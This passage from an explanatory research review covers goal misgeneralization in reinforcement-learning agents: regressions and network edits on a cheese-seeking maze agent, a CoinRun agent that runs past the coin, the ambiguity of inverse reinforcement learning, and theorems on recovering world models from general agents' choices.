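The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these was larger. Leaving out the first reduced prediction accuracy the most, to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others reduced it by less than a percentage point.

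The researchers chose these three from six overlapping distances, each useful alone. They report that only these three had weights that kept the same sign when the six-distance regression was repeated on 2,000 random splits of the data. However, in their tables, the weight on the straight-line distance to the cheese is +0.523 in the six-distance regression and −0.516 in the three-distance one. Either one sign is a misprint, or the direction of the effect depends on which other distances the regression includes.

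Results from other networks also cast doubt on whether the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese matters. Mini and colleagues repeated the analysis on 13 networks trained with top-right blocks of different sizes. The distance from the cheese to the corner and the number of steps to the cheese had negative weights in all 13, but the straight-line distance had a negative weight in nine, zero in three and a positive weight in one.

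The researchers use the straight-line distance to argue that seeing the cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it. If the agent were only trying to reach the cheese quickly, its choice would depend on the distance in steps, not on how close the cheese is on the other side of a wall. The two distances are strongly correlated (0.89), so their effects are hard to separate.

### Editing the network

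To see what drives the choice, Mini and colleagues looked at a layer about halfway through the network. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In 11 channels, the location of the high numbers moved with the cheese. The researchers then changed the layer's activity while the agent was running, without retraining it.

Some of these edits used the difference between the network's activity in two versions of a maze. The "cheese vector" is the activity with cheese in the maze minus the activity without it. The "corner vector" is the difference in activity between the original maze and one altered to have a path to the extreme top right.

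| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Copy the 11 channels from a maze with the cheese in a different place | The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of mazes |
| Copy them from a maze with the cheese in the same place | It changed in 11% of mazes |
| Raise one number in one channel | The agent often went to the matching place in the maze |
| Subtract the cheese vector | The agent was much less likely to head for the cheese |
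| Add the cheese vector | No effect |
| Add the corner vector | The agent was more likely to head for the corner |
| Subtract the corner vector | The agent was no less likely to head for the corner |

The first three edits are good evidence that the network uses these channels to decide where to go. It must use others too, because moving the real cheese redirected the agent more reliably than any edit did.

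It is less clear that the cheese vector represents a desire for cheese. In some mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so subtracting it may stop the network from detecting the cheese instead of weakening its tendency to seek the cheese. That would also explain why adding the vector did nothing, since the network could already detect the cheese. But in at least one maze, subtracting the vector and hiding the cheese led to different behavior.

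### One goal, several goals or a habit?

In most of the test mazes, the agent Mini and colleagues studied left the route to the corner to get the cheese, which doesn't fit the explanation that it has a single wrong goal, the corner. That explanation does fit the agent trained with the cheese always in the corner.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. The regressions support this, because a random choice between the cheese and the corner would not depend on the layout of the maze. The edits support it too, since the researchers could weaken the pull of the cheese while strengthening the pull of the corner.

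But an agent's choice can vary with the layout even if its goals don't switch on and off. Suppose an agent values the cheese at 10 and the corner at 6, reaching either ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. It will choose the cheese if the cheese is at most four steps farther away than the corner, and the corner otherwise. An observer would see it pursue different goals in different mazes, although it always maximizes the same reward.

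Under this simple version, the number of steps to the corner should matter as much as the number of steps to the cheese, but on its own it predicted the choice no better than always guessing the cheese. The best predictor was the distance between the cheese and the corner, where the agent had found the cheese in training. Perhaps the agent learned to go to the top-right area and look for cheese there, and responds less reliably to cheese in unfamiliar places.

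The remaining possibility is that the agent tends to move up and to the right. It can't be following this rule literally, because it finds its way around walls, and raising a single number can send it somewhere else. But a weaker tendency could still influence its choices at forks. The agent sometimes stops well short of the top-right corner, which is odd if the corner is its goal. Mini and colleagues did not test for this tendency separately, but Langosco and colleagues did in another game.

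### Running past the coin

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

This could mean that the agent was trying to reach the wall or that it had learned to keep moving right. To find out which, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time. An agent whose goal was the wall would have stopped or come back.

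The agent's value estimates suggested a different goal, reaching the wall. They were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from these estimates would have been wrong about what it did next.

Running through the wall doesn't prove that the agent has only a habit, because an agent whose goal was to be as far right as possible would do the same. A level where the agent must first walk a long way left to get farther right could distinguish the two.

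Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test to distinguish a goal from a habit. It compares how probable a path is if the agent is pursuing some goal with how probable it is if the agent is following a rule without a goal. They tried the test on a small grid, using paths they had designed themselves. A path to the goal's old location was about eight million times as probable if the agent was pursuing a goal. A path on which the agent got stuck after its starting point changed was about 14 times as probable if it was following a rule without one.

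On this grid, the researchers considered only goals of reaching particular squares. If they had included the goal of collecting a reward for every step to the right, an agent that ran right forever would also have counted as pursuing a goal. The test's result therefore depends on which goals the researchers consider.

### Why reaching the coin proves little

An agent can also get the coin without having it as a goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, a standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The paper suggests that the standard agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

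Suppose an agent that pursues the coin gets it in 95% of levels, and one that ignores it gets it in 55.5%. Getting the coin once multiplies the odds that the agent is pursuing it by only 1.7, while missing it divides them by about nine. A miss is ambiguous, though, if the agent died on the way. The clearest evidence comes from levels where the agent has to turn back for the coin. The same paper describes an agent trained with a different method that turned back where the standard agent stayed stuck.

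Training the agent in some situations where the two goals require different actions can prevent the problem. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced how often the agent ran past it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. In the maze, a little variety was less effective, and agents kept using location as a clue until the cheese could appear in quite a large area.

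### Many rewards explain the same behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behavior and a description of its environment. The problem rarely has a unique solution, even if the agent behaves perfectly. Langosco and colleagues give two reasons for this, which they credit to Amin and Singh (2016).

Some reward functions lead to the same choices in every environment. For example, doubling all the rewards in the one-way-door task would never change which action is best. We can't tell these reward functions apart by observing the agent's choices, but this ambiguity is mostly harmless because the agent will act the same way under any of them.

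Other reward functions lead to the same choices only in the situations the observer has seen. Suppose an agent in the one-way-door task always takes the left exit, which is worth 10. It may still value the exits of the back room more. They are one step farther away, so with a discount factor of 0.9, the left exit is the best choice as long as they are worth less than about 11.1. An agent that valued them at 11 would always take the left exit, but it would go to the back room if the left exit were also one step farther away.

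Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze. When they then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not determined whether the goal was a yellow object or a line, so an observer who had watched all of the training could not have known which the agent would choose.

Testing the agent in more environments rules out more reward functions, but only if the candidate reward functions imply different behavior in the new environments. We also have to make an assumption about how well the agent plays. If it makes mistakes, the reward function that best fits its behavior may partly describe those mistakes.

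### Recovering a model of the world from choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its choices between them reveal approximately how likely each action is to lead to each next state. They call these probabilities a world model. Their approach infers the environment from the agent's goals and behavior, whereas inverse reinforcement learning uses the environment and behavior to infer the goal.

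Suppose we want to know p, the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The procedure works as follows:

1. Give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can start with action a and then, in n tries of action a in state s, reach s′ at most k times. Or it can start with a different action, b, and reach s′ more than k times in n tries.
2. Record only its first action, which shows which of the two it is attempting.
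3. Repeat with larger values of k until the agent switches from b to a.
4. If it switches at k*, estimate p as (k* − ½)/n.

For example, suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of tries and n is 10. The chance of at most six successes is 35%, so a perfect agent bets on more than six. The chance of at most seven is 62%, so the agent switches its bet at k = 7, and the estimate is 0.65. With 100 tries, it switches at k = 70, and the estimate is 0.695.

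An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. Let δ be its failure rate, defined so that its chance of achieving any goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let D be the depth of the goals, meaning the number of subgoals the agent has to complete in order. For the procedure above, D = 2n + 1. Richens and colleagues proved that the error is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((D − 1)(1 − δ)) )

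If p is 0.5, D is 101 and δ is 0.5, the error is at most 0.1. Making the goals about four times as deep halves this limit. So even an agent that usually fails reveals an accurate model if it meets the condition for goals that are deep enough.

The guarantee is weakest for rare events. With p = 0.01, D = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error can be almost 0.015, which is larger than the probability. An agent could meet the condition without distinguishing a 1% risk of disaster from no risk.

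Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in random environments with 20 states and five actions. For agents trained on 10,000 steps of experience, the average error was 0.066 with goals of depth 10 and 0.032 with goals of depth 100. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. But these agents were built with an explicit world model and used it to choose their actions. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model an agent already has, but it doesn't show that agents built without one acquire it.

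### Why the theorem says little about narrow agents

The theorem applies to agents that can take on many different goals. The maze and CoinRun agents can't be given goals, so they can't be offered the choices it requires. They may still have learned something about their environments, as the Sokoban agent that plans its moves evidently did, but the theorem doesn't show that they must have.

It also leaves out agents that think only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of such an agent may reveal nothing about the probabilities, even if it acts optimally. If every action has the same chance of reaching the goal on the next step, all the actions are equally good, whether that chance is 1% or 99%.

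The theorem also applies only if the agent can get from every state to every other state. This excludes the one-way-door task and any other task with irreversible actions, so the theorem doesn't show that a capable agent must know which of its mistakes are permanent.

The original proof assumed that the agent sees the whole state and never acts randomly. Cifuentes (2026) showed in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that neither assumption is necessary if δ is below one half. Without this limit, the agent's choices could reveal nothing, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two options always has at least half the best possible chance of success.

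Cifuentes also points out that the goals in the proof require little of the agent. There is no time limit, so the agent can wander at random until it reaches the right state, and it only has to think about its first action. An agent could therefore pass the test by judging probabilities well, without being able to find its way anywhere. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if the agent also had to reach the goal quickly.

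Real agents are also better at some goals than others. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that the original theorem doesn't show which transitions an agent models accurately, and proposes guarantees for individual transitions. Such guarantees would suit an agent that is reliable in only part of its environment.

Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the agent's policy contains enough information to work out the model. Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show whether the agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. A lookup table listing the best action for every goal and situation would also meet the theorem's conditions without predicting anything.
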